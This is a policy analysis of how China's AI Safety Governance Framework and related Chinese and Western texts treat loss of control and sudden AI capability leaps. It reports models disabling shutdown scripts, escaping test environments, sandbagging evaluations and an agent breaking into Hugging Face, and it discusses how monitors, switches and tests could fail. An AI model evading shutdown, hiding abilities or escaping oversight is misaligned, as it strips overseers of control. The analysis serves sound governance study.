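# Loss of control from sudden AI capability leaps in national regulatory frameworks

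## What loss of control and a sudden capability leap mean

On 15 September 2025, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, an official guide to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and measures against them. One risk it lists is AI escaping human control. The committee wrote, as translated by Jiang (2025) in the *China Daily* article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, that the possibility of AI one day making "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence" "cannot be excluded". After such a leap, the committee wrote, AI might gather resources for itself, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humanity for control.

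Authorities in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom also treat loss of control over AI as a security risk. TC260 went further by explicitly tying it to a sudden leap in AI capability. That is unusual in an official text, especially a Chinese one. Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that control over politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules so far. The drafting also involved more than academics. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator, guided it, and the acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei.

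"Cannot be excluded" (*bù páichú* in Chinese) still commits to little, since it asserts a possibility without giving a probability or a date. The translations also differ. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, translates the claim simply as AI "may undergo" such leaps.

The sentence also joins two separate questions: whether an AI system can escape control, and whether AI ability can jump. A model could become far better at chemistry overnight and still switch off when told to. Control could also be lost without any leap, for example if a ministry handed so many decisions to mediocre software that nobody could take them back. Whether any rule would catch a jump early enough is a third question, and the answer depends mostly on who tests what and how often.

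### Loss of control

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, though people use the term much more loosely. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public sources, called the term "poorly defined to date". Most of what people mean by it takes one of three forms.

The mildest form of loss of control is an agent that breaks its limits in one task. An agent is an AI system that carries out a job by itself, for instance by running programs or using websites. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the committee TC260, describes models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and models that broke out of an isolated test environment and entered real outside systems to raise their test scores. In such cases people lose control temporarily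 and in one place, and they can usually still cut the power or revoke the passwords. The framework lists this behaviour among the technical flaws of models. It puts escape from human control in a separate class, "derivative" risks, which covers AI's wider effects on society.

A system that nobody can stop is far more serious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, reserves the term "loss of control" for AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual argument for how this could happen: a system that pursues almost any objective hard enough will tend to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because all of these help it achieve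 the objective. The argument does not require the system to be conscious, so the "self-awareness" in TC260's sentence is not essential to it.

Control can also be lost gradually as people hand decisions over to machines, which researchers often call passive loss of control. Firms and agencies delegate because their competitors do, or because the results look good, until the decisions have become too complex or opaque for anyone to supervise. For example, a grid operator might let software balance the electricity load for ten years. The off switch still works and the software does not resist, but no one dares to press the switch because no one on the staff remembers how to balance the load by hand. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) extends the idea to courts swamped by AI-generated fake evidence, where judges lose control of the process although no AI gains it.

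Definitions differ in which of these forms they include. Tsinghua CISS found no established Chinese definition of loss of control for AI and proposed that it occurs when a system fails to operate in line with the objectives people intended, or when people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The second condition is close to the definition above, but the first is so broad that it would include a chatbot getting a date wrong. Uuk and colleagues consider control lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what the system does, which may happen well before it becomes impossible to switch off. The Chinese framework can also confuse readers because it uses the same phrase for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, where people misuse information from a model that still follows instructions as well as it did before.

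### Two meanings of "sudden"

In TC260's sentence, "sudden" describes the rise in machine ability. Other writers use the word for the loss of control itself. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate catastrophic risks. *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026), a question-and-answer piece from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, borrows Hemingway's line about going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly". Loss of control need not happen at the same speed as the rise in ability. Oversight can weaken for years and then fail within hours, even if the machine has gained no new ability.

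A sudden capability leap is a large and fast rise in what AI can do, compared with the earlier trend or with the time overseers need to react.

A leap can be defined as progress much faster than the earlier trend. Suppose the length of task a model can finish on its own has doubled every four months for several years, then grows eightfold in a single month. That is a year's progress in one month, and a forecast based on the earlier trend would have been badly wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for surprises of this general kind when it notes that new capabilities "sometimes emerge unpredictably".

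If a leap is measured against a regulator's reaction time, even steady, predictable growth can count as one. Suppose an ability doubles every four months, exactly as forecast, and a regulator reviews it once a year. The ability doubles three times between reviews, which is eightfold growth, so a model that could finish a one-hour task at one review can finish an eight-hour task at the next. The growth between reviews is 2 raised to the power *T*/*d*, where *T* is the time between reviews and *d* is the doubling time. If the regulator then needs six months to write and impose a safeguard, the safeguard takes effect eighteen months after the last reassuring test, when the ability has grown about 23-fold.

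A steady rise and a true break call for different remedies. If an ability grows steadily at eightfold a year, testing every four months would limit the growth between tests to a factor of two. No testing schedule gives the same protection against a true break, which can fall between any two tests, so overseers need a safety margin set in advance. Overseers who test yearly may not know which case they face, because an ability that stayed flat for eleven months and rose eightfold in the twelfth would produce the same two readings as one that rose steadily.

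TC260's wording fits both meanings. The Chinese word for "leap", *yuèqiān*, is also the physics term for an electron's jump between energy levels, which suggests a break. But whether a leap is "beyond-expectation" depends on whose expectations are used. Jiang reports that in the preface to the same 2025 framework, the committee used almost the same phrase for breakthroughs since the first edition, including the arrival of high-performance reasoning models. By that standard, a leap beyond expectation had already happened.

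### The machinery of a leap, and of noticing one

The mechanism people most often have in mind for a leap is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better still. This matters because it would shorten the doubling time. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, four doublings fit into eleven months, and a yearly reviewer would find a rise of more than sixteenfold instead of the eightfold rise expected from the old trend. This arithmetic leaves out bottlenecks that may slow real research, such as a shortage of chips or of time for experiments. In the preface to its 2026 edition, TC260 wrote that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself in this way, and called for vigilance about whether its speed and direction will outrun human foresight.

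A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws often define the class by the amount of computation developers use in training, which is easy to count but an imperfect measure of ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after the initial training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone. A rule based only on the size of the initial training run could miss a leap from either source.

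An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers and governments rely on evaluations for decisions about release, though laboratory results do not reliably predict behaviour outside the laboratory, and some models can now distinguish tests from real use. A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and tests how close its models are to reaching them. This is sensible, but the warning level has to be low enough that a model cannot pass one test without an alarm and then cross the threshold before the next. If tests are yearly and tested ability doubles every four months, the warning level would have to be one eighth of the threshold.

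### When a framework names a risk, and with what force

A risk counts as named when it has its own entry in an official list, with a description that distinguishes it from the other risks. Naming a risk has practical effect when the drafters also attach a task to the entry. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI does both for loss of control, which Uuk and colleagues note is one of four systemic risks that developers must assess and mitigate. In EU law, a systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. China's 2025 framework lists loss of control among nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer describe the countermeasures that go with it, including "circuit breakers" and one-click control for extreme situations.

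The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of loss of control from human-level AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought the near-term likelihood was low.

The force of a text that names a risk depends on what kind of text it is. Technical guidance has the least force because it sets out what firms and agencies should do but carries no penalty of its own. Sheehan and Singer put China's framework in this category, alongside the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A voluntary code commits the companies that sign it, and it has more force when a law backs it, as the EU's AI Act backs the Code of Practice. An executive order is a president's instruction to government agencies. It can take effect at once, but a successor can cancel it just as fast. President Biden signed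 an order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. A statute is the most durable because courts enforce it and repealing it takes another vote of the legislature. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, lists California's Senate Bill 53 among the texts that name loss of control. It also lists the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress, but a bill has no legal force until Congress passes it.

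China is hard to place on this ladder because technical standards there can work almost like law. Developers must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration before a public launch and meet its standards, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). One such standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025, although its translators at Georgetown University doubted that officials could enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive industry. Guidance can also lead to standards. TC260 published a draft plan of standards four months after the first edition of its framework, and ten days after the second edition it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. The sentence about leaps may yet contribute to something with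 more legal force, but for now the official text that describes a sudden leap most plainly is among those with the least.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

English speakers use "safety" for protection against harm in general and "security" for protection against attackers. Chinese has one word for both, *ānquán* (Center for AI Policy, *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, 2025). The word appears twice on the cover of TC260's framework, in the title, which the committee translates as "AI Safety Governance Framework", and in the committee's own name, where the English is "Cybersecurity". Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI in the newsletter ChinAI, often writes "safety/security" instead of choosing one.

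*Ānquán* also covers political security. China Media Project examined Chinese standards for AI *ānquán* that list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A Chinese company that pledges "AI safety" may therefore mainly mean filtering political content. Guo and Zhang (2026) argue more generally that the major jurisdictions use the same vocabulary to govern different things. Broad statements about *ānquán* therefore call for caution, including hopeful ones that China and the West are worried about the same dangers. The ambiguity matters less for the sentence on leaps, where either "safety" or "security" would work as a translation, because TC260 specified what it feared, including machines that copy themselves and seize resources.

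## China's AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

The sentence about sudden leaps comes from the second of three editions. The committee released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, each time during China's annual Cybersecurity Week. All three contain a passage about people losing control of AI. The biggest change between editions was in how the committee thought that would happen.

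| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would bring the danger on | Fast development of AI | A sudden leap in intelligence, beyond expectation | AI that improves itself and so speeds up its own progress |
| How firmly the committee put it | Not ruled out | Cannot be excluded | The acceleration is already visible; whether it will exceed human control is an open question |
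| Where the passage stands | Last of the ethical risks | Among the derivative risks | In the preface |

### From fast development to self-acceleration

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks, the last of which, after discrimination and upheaval in the social order, is AI becoming "uncontrollable in the future". The official English version states that "there is a risk" of AI acquiring resources on its own, copying itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and trying to seize control from humans. The Chinese text is more cautious. China Media Project's *responding to ai risks* (2024), which translates directly from the Chinese, introduces these possibilities with "it is not ruled out that". The committee kept this hedge in Chinese in 2025, though a reader comparing the official English of 2024 with the *China Daily* translation of 2025 could easily conclude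 that it had become less sure.

The list of things AI might do hardly changed either; the committee added only a sudden leap in capability. Taken seriously, the 2025 sentence would require far more preparation than the 2024 one, because people would have to prepare for a leap before it happened.

The committee also moved the passage. Version 1.0 divided risks into inherent risks, which come from flaws in the technology, and application risks, which come from its use. Version 2.0 added a third class, derivative risks, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, an article by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* incorrectly attributes the third class to version 1.0 as well.

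Jiang reports that the new class containing sudden leaps also includes falling demand for human labour, computing centres' consumption of electricity, land and water, and people's emotional dependence on AI products. The grouping is odd because a ministry can follow these gradual changes in its annual statistics and correct them by planning, but nobody could manage a sudden leap that way.

The 2025 sentence did not explain why a leap would happen. In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 warns about recursive self-improvement, which is a possible cause. The committee is concerned there about the direction of progress as well as its speed. This is a useful addition because progress could be slow enough for everyone to follow and still go in a direction nobody chose.

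The preface explains the drafters' reasons for writing the framework, while the countermeasures address the numbered risks in the body. Section 2.3 of the body covers derivative risks, which still include escape from human control. Concern about the pace of AI development now appears on the first page, whether or not the 2025 wording on leaps recurs in Section 2.3. Readers of the English edition may have trouble finding the derivative risks because the table of contents calls them "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in the heading for their countermeasures.

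Chinese officials and scholars also use words for "leap" to describe changes that have already happened. In the 2026 preface, the committee writes that AI has brought a jump (*yuèshēng*) in attackers' ability to automate and scale up cyberattacks. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that AI had made a major leap in capability since the end of 2025, from answering questions to carrying out tasks. He used *yuèqiān*, the same word as in the 2025 sentence. If the committee used the word as loosely in 2025, it may have meant only another step as large as the arrival of agents.

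### Evidence in the three editions

The committee cites no study, test or incident anywhere in version 1.0. The entry on uncontrollable AI is one sentence long and is based only on the observation that AI is developing fast.

Jiang reports from the preface to version 2.0 that the update was a response to new products, including reasoning models and small, efficient open models that had made AI much easier to deploy. This is decent evidence that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected, but it is irrelevant to whether a more capable system would escape control.

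In Version 3.0, by contrast, TC260 set evidence apart in numbered boxes. The first, on "unexpected autonomous behaviour", refers to industry reports about specific models that avoided shutdown, broke out of test environments, or, on discovering that they were being evaluated, deliberately performed worse or hid their actions to get a more favourable result. The second, on AI that carries out cyberattacks by itself, draws on research and tests in which advanced models repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks and got past the limits of the test environment.

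The first box names no model, company or date, so readers cannot check its claims from the text alone. One of its cases closely resembles an incident that *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its evaluation environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the committee meant this incident, the drafters took it up within about two months, which is quick for a standards body.

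In 2024, the framework treated acquiring outside resources as a future risk, alongside self-awareness and the struggle for control. In 2026, the committee lists it among the present flaws of models, in an entry on behaviour that departs from expectations. According to the entry, a model trying to finish a task may obtain system privileges and outside resources without permission, bypass security, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities and refuse users' instructions. This change gives developers a clear responsibility to act, because the risk is now classed as a flaw in their own models rather than a possible event in the distant future for which nobody in particular is responsible.

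The committee also lists loss of control among the application risks. It describes agents that form an intention to attack while pursuing a legitimate task, and warns that in serious cases this could cause large cybersecurity incidents without warning. It also describes one machine's failure spreading through a group of robots or vehicles. Both kinds of accident would be sudden but would not involve a leap in capability.

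The models that hid their abilities are the most relevant to sudden leaps. If a model can do eight-hour tasks but performs in tests as if it could do only one-hour tasks, its overseers will see an eightfold jump when it later uses its full ability, although that ability never changed. The committee concludes only that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations. But if the behaviour became common, regulators could not tell whether a model had really leaped or had just stopped hiding its ability, and their tests would have missed the change in either case.

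The committee gives no example or source in the preface for self-acceleration, the claim closest to a sudden leap. The evidence in the boxes concerns disobedience and hacking. It supports the view that AI can get out of control in particular tasks, but does not establish whether AI capability can increase suddenly.

### "Trustworthy application, preventing loss of control"

Version 1.0 set out four principles: be inclusive while ensuring safety, respond to risks with agility, combine technology with management, and cooperate openly. In 2025 the committee added a fifth, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. Two Chinese experts, in commentaries reported by Jiang, treat this principle as central to the revision. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.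 Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology wrote that the principle should guard against runaway risks to human survival.

Version 3.0 gives the principle more practical content. TC260 names out-of-control agent behaviour as a prominent risk and calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI "always remains under human control". Early warning is the measure that matters for sudden capability leaps, because the others mostly take effect after someone has noticed a problem.

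In the first principle of version 1.0, the committee promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The same principle in version 3.0 also covers risks to the survival and development of humanity. The committee now wants to study common international guidelines for "catastrophic risks" from AI, a term it did not use in 2024.

All of this falls under a general statement that makes the innovative development of AI the "first priority" and effective risk prevention the starting point and goal. These aims can conflict, for instance if a developer finds that its newest model is much more capable than expected and a competitor is about to release a similar one. The principles would support a regulator's decision to intervene or to wait equally well. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China was giving more weight to the opportunities of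 development than to risk, in both practice and rhetoric.

### Five levels of risk

In version 1.0, TC260 proposed grading AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and registering those whose "computing and reasoning capacities" had reached a certain threshold. This was an early form of a capability threshold, but TC260 gave no figure for it or test for measuring it.

Version 2.0 replaced this with a scheme for grading risks. According to SESEC, the scheme has five levels:

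1. low risk
2. moderate risk
3. considerable risk
4. major risk
5. extremely serious risk

The risk grade depends on the AI's application scenario, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. In version 3.0 the committee keeps these factors and uses the grade to choose countermeasures.

The scheme works well for ordinary differences between products. A model that recommends films to a few thousand people poses little risk. If a city uses the same model to run the water supply for five million, the grade should rise because the scenario is more dangerous and the scale much larger.

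A capability leap is harder to catch because it changes only one of the factors. If the supplier of the water system replaces its model overnight with a far more capable one, the level of intelligence rises while the scenario and scale stay the same. A regulator will know about the rise only if somebody measures the level again after the update, so an annual grading could be wrong for months.

The scheme is even weaker for models that are not yet on sale. A new model in a developer's laboratory has no scenario of use and very few users, so it rates as low risk on two of the factors. But several of the cases in the committee's boxes took place in test environments. A grader could correct for this by giving the level of intelligence more weight than the other factors, or by treating internal testing as a scenario of use.

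Sheehan and Singer call the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and note that the committee wants each sector's regulators to adapt it. Adapting it by sector makes sense for most risks, since a health regulator knows more about hospitals than a cybersecurity committee does, but it could be slow when a general-purpose model's capabilities leap. The same model may be used in banks, hospitals and power stations, and each regulator would have to discover the change and revise its grades separately.

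### Circuit breakers, one-click control and human decisions

Version 1.0 ends with a table that pairs each risk with countermeasures. TC260 listed only one technical countermeasure for uncontrollable AI, and listed the same one for upheaval in the social order. Under this measure, AI systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and other areas that affect public safety or health should have efficient emergency controls. Such controls would help the operators of a power station whose AI began to behave strangely, but the measure would not address a model that copied itself out of a developer's laboratory, because laboratories are not among the listed areas.

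Some of the better advice in version 1.0 is in the guidelines for users in key sectors. These users should avoid relying completely on AI for decisions, record when staff reject the AI's decisions, and be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. This advice is right for a grid operator whose staff are forgetting how to balance the load by hand. The committee also told developers to run regular safety tests and ensure that commercial versions could revert to earlier ones. Reverting is a good response to an unexpected leap if the developer still controls the new model, because it restores a model whose abilities people have already tested.

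Sheehan and Singer found both circuit breakers and one-click control in version 2.0. An electrical circuit breaker cuts the power automatically when the current passes a set limit. An AI equivalent might suspend an agent as soon as it tried to obtain new passwords or send large amounts of data outside the company. One-click control instead relies on a person to decide that something is wrong and stop the system with a single command.

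Automatic control is more useful against a sudden capability leap because it works at machine speed. But its designers have to set the limits in advance, based on what they think the system might do, and a much more capable model could cause harm without crossing any of them. One-click control is more flexible because a person can respond to something the designers didn't foresee, but only if that person notices in time.

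Both also assume that the system will not tamper with the switch. The committee's evidence from 2026 includes models that altered or disabled the script meant to shut them down. A stop command that runs on the same computer as the model, with files the model can edit, is therefore a poor safeguard. The switch should be somewhere the model cannot reach, for example in the power supply or in a separate system that issues and cancels passwords.

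Open models make the problem worse because their developers publish the model files, which anyone can then run on their own computers. In version 3.0, TC260 acknowledges that users may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open models and that developers cannot update or repair every copy. If a dangerous ability were discovered after publication, one-click control would work only for the copies on the developer's own servers.

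The remaining countermeasure is human control, which comes first in version 2.0's appendix on the fundamental principles for trustworthy AI. People should have a system of control at the critical stages of an AI system, so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". This does more against gradual loss of control than against sudden loss, because it obliges an organisation to keep somebody who understands the decisions. Its weakness is that human review is slow. If an agent proposes 2,000 actions an hour and a single employee has to approve them, the employee has less than two seconds for each and will soon approve them all. Limiting the requirement to "critical stages" means that nobody has to approve everything, but much then depends on who decides which stages are critical.

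Chinese rules for AI agents include a similar idea. Under these rules, the news site Forkast reports, users keep "the ultimate decision-making authority over autonomous agent actions". The idea is so common in AI policy that it need not have come from the framework.

Version 3.0 also covers agents at much greater length, and its appendix on managing their risks is longer than the other two appendices combined. The officials who presented the new edition talked a good deal about testing, which is necessary to detect a capability leap. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described tests whose content and scope change with the technology, with emergency tests between the scheduled ones. Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would do spot checks.

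Emergency tests and outside verification are the part of the Chinese approach best suited to catching a sudden capability leap. Emergency tests can follow an unexpected event instead of waiting for the next scheduled test, and outside verification makes it harder for a company to overlook an awkward result. How well this would work depends on details that Li did not give, especially what would trigger an emergency test. Testing after any major update would catch many leaps, but testing only after a serious incident would usually be too late.

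Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the Cyberspace Administration's centre for data and technology, told CCTV News that China still lacked regular professional testing of safety guardrails and testing for poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components. These tests are more basic than any for loss of control. A year earlier, Sheehan and Singer wrote that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind that of the United States.

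### Authors and legal force

TC260's full English name, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of SAC, places it within the Standardization Administration of China, but Sheehan and Singer describe it as an organisation under the Cyberspace Administration. The way the framework was drafted supports their description. According to the Cyberspace Administration's announcement of version 2.0, translated by Geopolitechs, the national computer emergency response centre organised the work, and AI institutions, research institutes and companies took part. For version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names TC260 as the organiser. The first participants it lists are the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the Cyberspace Administration's centre for data and technology, which employ Li and Wang. So part of the regulator helped to write the guidance, and its staff then explained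 it on state television.

None of the editions is legally binding. Geopolitechs calls the first a "toolbox" and argues that the Cyberspace Administration, having regulated generative AI early, is in no hurry to issue more binding rules and instead keeps its influence by updating the framework each year. On this view, the lack of legal force is deliberate, because a guide that changes every September can follow the technology more closely than a statute, and the regulator does not have to defend earlier mistakes in court.

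Companies still have reasons to comply. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen called version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. In the Chinese version of the interview on CCTV News, Wen compared the framework to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, and said companies should therefore meet its recommendations first. Wen also expected compliance to win users' trust. For a company that needs the Cyberspace Administration's approval for its next product, the recommendations may be almost as binding as orders.

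The labelling of AI-generated content shows how a recommendation becomes a rule. In September 2024, TC260 called for standards on both visible and hidden labels. The following January, it included the subject in its draft plan of standards. By October 2025, about a year after the initial call, some of the labelling standards were final and in effect, according to Sheehan and Singer.

Loss of control will be harder to standardise than labelling. An inspector can see whether a picture has a label, but checking whether people could still stop an AI system after a leap in its abilities would require a test for abilities the system does not yet have. A standard could more easily cover the arrangements around the system, such as whether the off switch is separate from the model and whether staff practise using it. Inspectors can already check these arrangements, which would help in a leap as well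 as in an ordinary failure.

The planned grading standard is a first step. SESEC gives its title as "Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application", and if it covers only applications, as the title suggests, it will share the framework's weakness in handling models that are not yet in use. Standards can also start in industry. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told CCTV News that industry bodies could bring users and security companies together to write group standards, which might later become industry or national ones. This approach could suit agents, because the companies that run them see the failures first.

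### Foreign and domestic readers

Sheehan and Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, concluded that version 2.0 of the framework was mainly a roadmap for the Chinese bureaucracy and only secondarily an example for other countries. Version 1.0 had led quickly to domestic standards, and version 2.0 appeared at Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, rather than at the United Nations General Assembly the following week, where China presented a different initiative. There was also evidence of a diplomatic purpose, since the committee had linked the framework to China's Global AI Governance Initiative, issued official English translations of both editions and called for international cooperation. The intended audience matters because warnings written mainly for Chinese officials and companies are a better guide to future rules than warnings that China wants other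 governments to hear.

Thorbecke takes the opposite view of version 3.0, arguing that its release in English shows it was "clearly aimed for Western audiences". The translation is weak evidence, because the committee had translated the earlier editions too and the launch was again at Cybersecurity Week. The testing officials and the planned grading standard also suggest an audience in China, since only readers there have any reason to prepare for spot checks by Chinese regulators.

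Some passages are aimed at foreign readers. In both 2024 and 2026, TC260 lists among the risks of AI that certain countries use export restrictions to cut off supplies of chips and software, which Chinese developers already know. In version 3.0, it also promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Geopolitechs expects to represent China and its allies on AI abroad.

Different passages may therefore be written for different audiences, and the principle on loss of control is one of the more outward-looking. In it, the committee calls for international consensus on governance and for trustworthy use of AI worldwide. The grading scheme and the developers' duties, by contrast, are meant for people whom Chinese regulators can inspect. Sheehan and Singer's conclusion probably still holds for the framework as a whole, but it is weaker evidence that the fears about loss of control will become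 domestic rules as quickly as the labels did.

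## How Chinese leaders, state researchers and Party journals rank the risk

The warning in TC260's framework comes from a standards committee, and it would carry more weight if China's leaders repeated it, state researchers thought it urgent, or regulators made companies act on it. In 2026, Xi Jinping repeated part of the warning and regulators wrote some duties for AI agents. But a leading state think tank had ranked loss of control below leaks of chatbot data.

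### Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech

At the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi said that AI was advancing "at a staggering speed", so it was necessary to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to keep AI under human control at all times. The English wording comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI. MIRI picked quotations that make China look cooperative, but Chinese state media have repeated the passage on warning systems many times since.

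Xi and TC260 share some vocabulary. Xi asked for attention to AI's "intrinsic and derivative risks", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). TC260 had introduced "derivative" as a class of risk ten months earlier. In September 2026, TC260 then put Xi's list of systems into version 3.0 of the framework almost unchanged. So the framework is close enough to the leadership to share its language, which one could not assume of a technical guide.

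In these remarks, Xi did not repeat the sentence about leaps. "Staggering speed" describes progress too fast for the people overseeing it to keep up with, which can happen without a sudden jump in capabilities.

Zhang (2026), in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, a *People's Daily* article, has since proposed that the systems include closer monitoring of high-risk AI, records that auditors can check, human fallback and regular emergency drills. Drills are a good idea because they show whether people can use a shutdown procedure. But Zhang heads a regional academy of social sciences in Guangxi, so the article is an interpretation of Xi's speech and does not commit any ministry to these measures.

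In the most quoted line of the speech, Xi compared AI to a *qiānlǐmǎ*, a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day. He wanted it to run both fast and steadily. In *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道*, a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, Shao, Zhou and Tang (2026) add that without reins the horse could run wild and escape its rider. China's ambassador to the United Nations had already warned of a "runaway wild horse" in 2023, and wanted people to be able to press a stop button at critical moments.

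Qiushi's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal, compares AI to a horse that should run both fast and steadily. It treats speed and control as compatible, describing stability without speed as stagnation and speed without stability as recklessness. The risks it lists are biased algorithms, narrow information feeds and misuse of data. It does not mention that AI might one day act outside human control.

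### The Qiushi article on an "intelligence explosion"

The print edition of *Qiushi* carried a much stronger warning on 16 November 2026. Qing (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* that frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints. Qing added that during an "intelligence explosion", a runaway burst of progress, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival.

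In TC260's 2025 account, AI leaps in capability, then gathers resources and competes for control. Qing adds that the AI's goals may change during the leap. If so, a developer who had carefully tested a model's goals beforehand would still know little about its goals afterward.

The warning is one sentence in a long article. It comes at the end of a paragraph on cross-border risks, after deepfakes of politicians, automated attacks on water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing gives no source for the signs that models are breaking away.

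The Chinese term is also ambiguous. *Trump on superintelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong (jacquesthibs, 2026), notes that some Chinese readers take *zhìnéng bàofā* more loosely, as "intelligence burst". *Bàofā* is the ordinary word for a volcanic eruption or an epidemic outbreak, so it suggests something sudden without necessarily implying that AI improves itself. Elsewhere in the article, Qing uses TC260's word for a leap, *yuèqiān*, but describes AI's abilities as leaping "continuously", which is closer to rapid progress than to a sudden break.

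jacquesthibs points out that the article also doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Qing complains that governance is too slow and too fragmented, because negotiating a single global technical standard can take years, and export controls and small clubs of rich countries shut out other countries. Qing cites World Bank figures that put a few developed countries' share at 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Qing's first remedy is to use AI to help governments respond faster.

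If AI improves steadily, faster governance can work as well as slower AI development, since more frequent reviews and slower growth both limit how much AI's abilities increase between reviews. In an intelligence explosion, which is the danger Qing describes, reviews would have to keep getting more frequent, so the proposed remedy of faster governance is weakest there.

Analysts disagree about whether the article signals a change of policy. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the Carnegie study of the framework, calls it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view.

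In June, Yang (2026) argued in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, published in the Party journal *Hongqi Wengao*, that AI is a tool, not a mysterious "digital life", and that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgment. Wen (2026) expressed a similar idea in the title of a July *Qiushi* commentary, *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain a human tool"). Nine days later, just after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, Zhong (2026) wrote on the *Qiushi* website, in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, that more and more observers considered loss of control a real risk. Zhong quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and also Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks such fears project human behaviour onto machines.

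The Party press became more worried between June and November. But two weeks after the *Qiushi* article, Zhang mentioned only "system loss of control", in a list with malicious misuse, and left out the intelligence explosion and human survival. If the leadership had adopted Qing's wording as policy, an article on this subject in the Party's main newspaper would be a natural place to repeat it. For now, it seems more likely that the Party allows its writers to discuss extinction but does not require them to.

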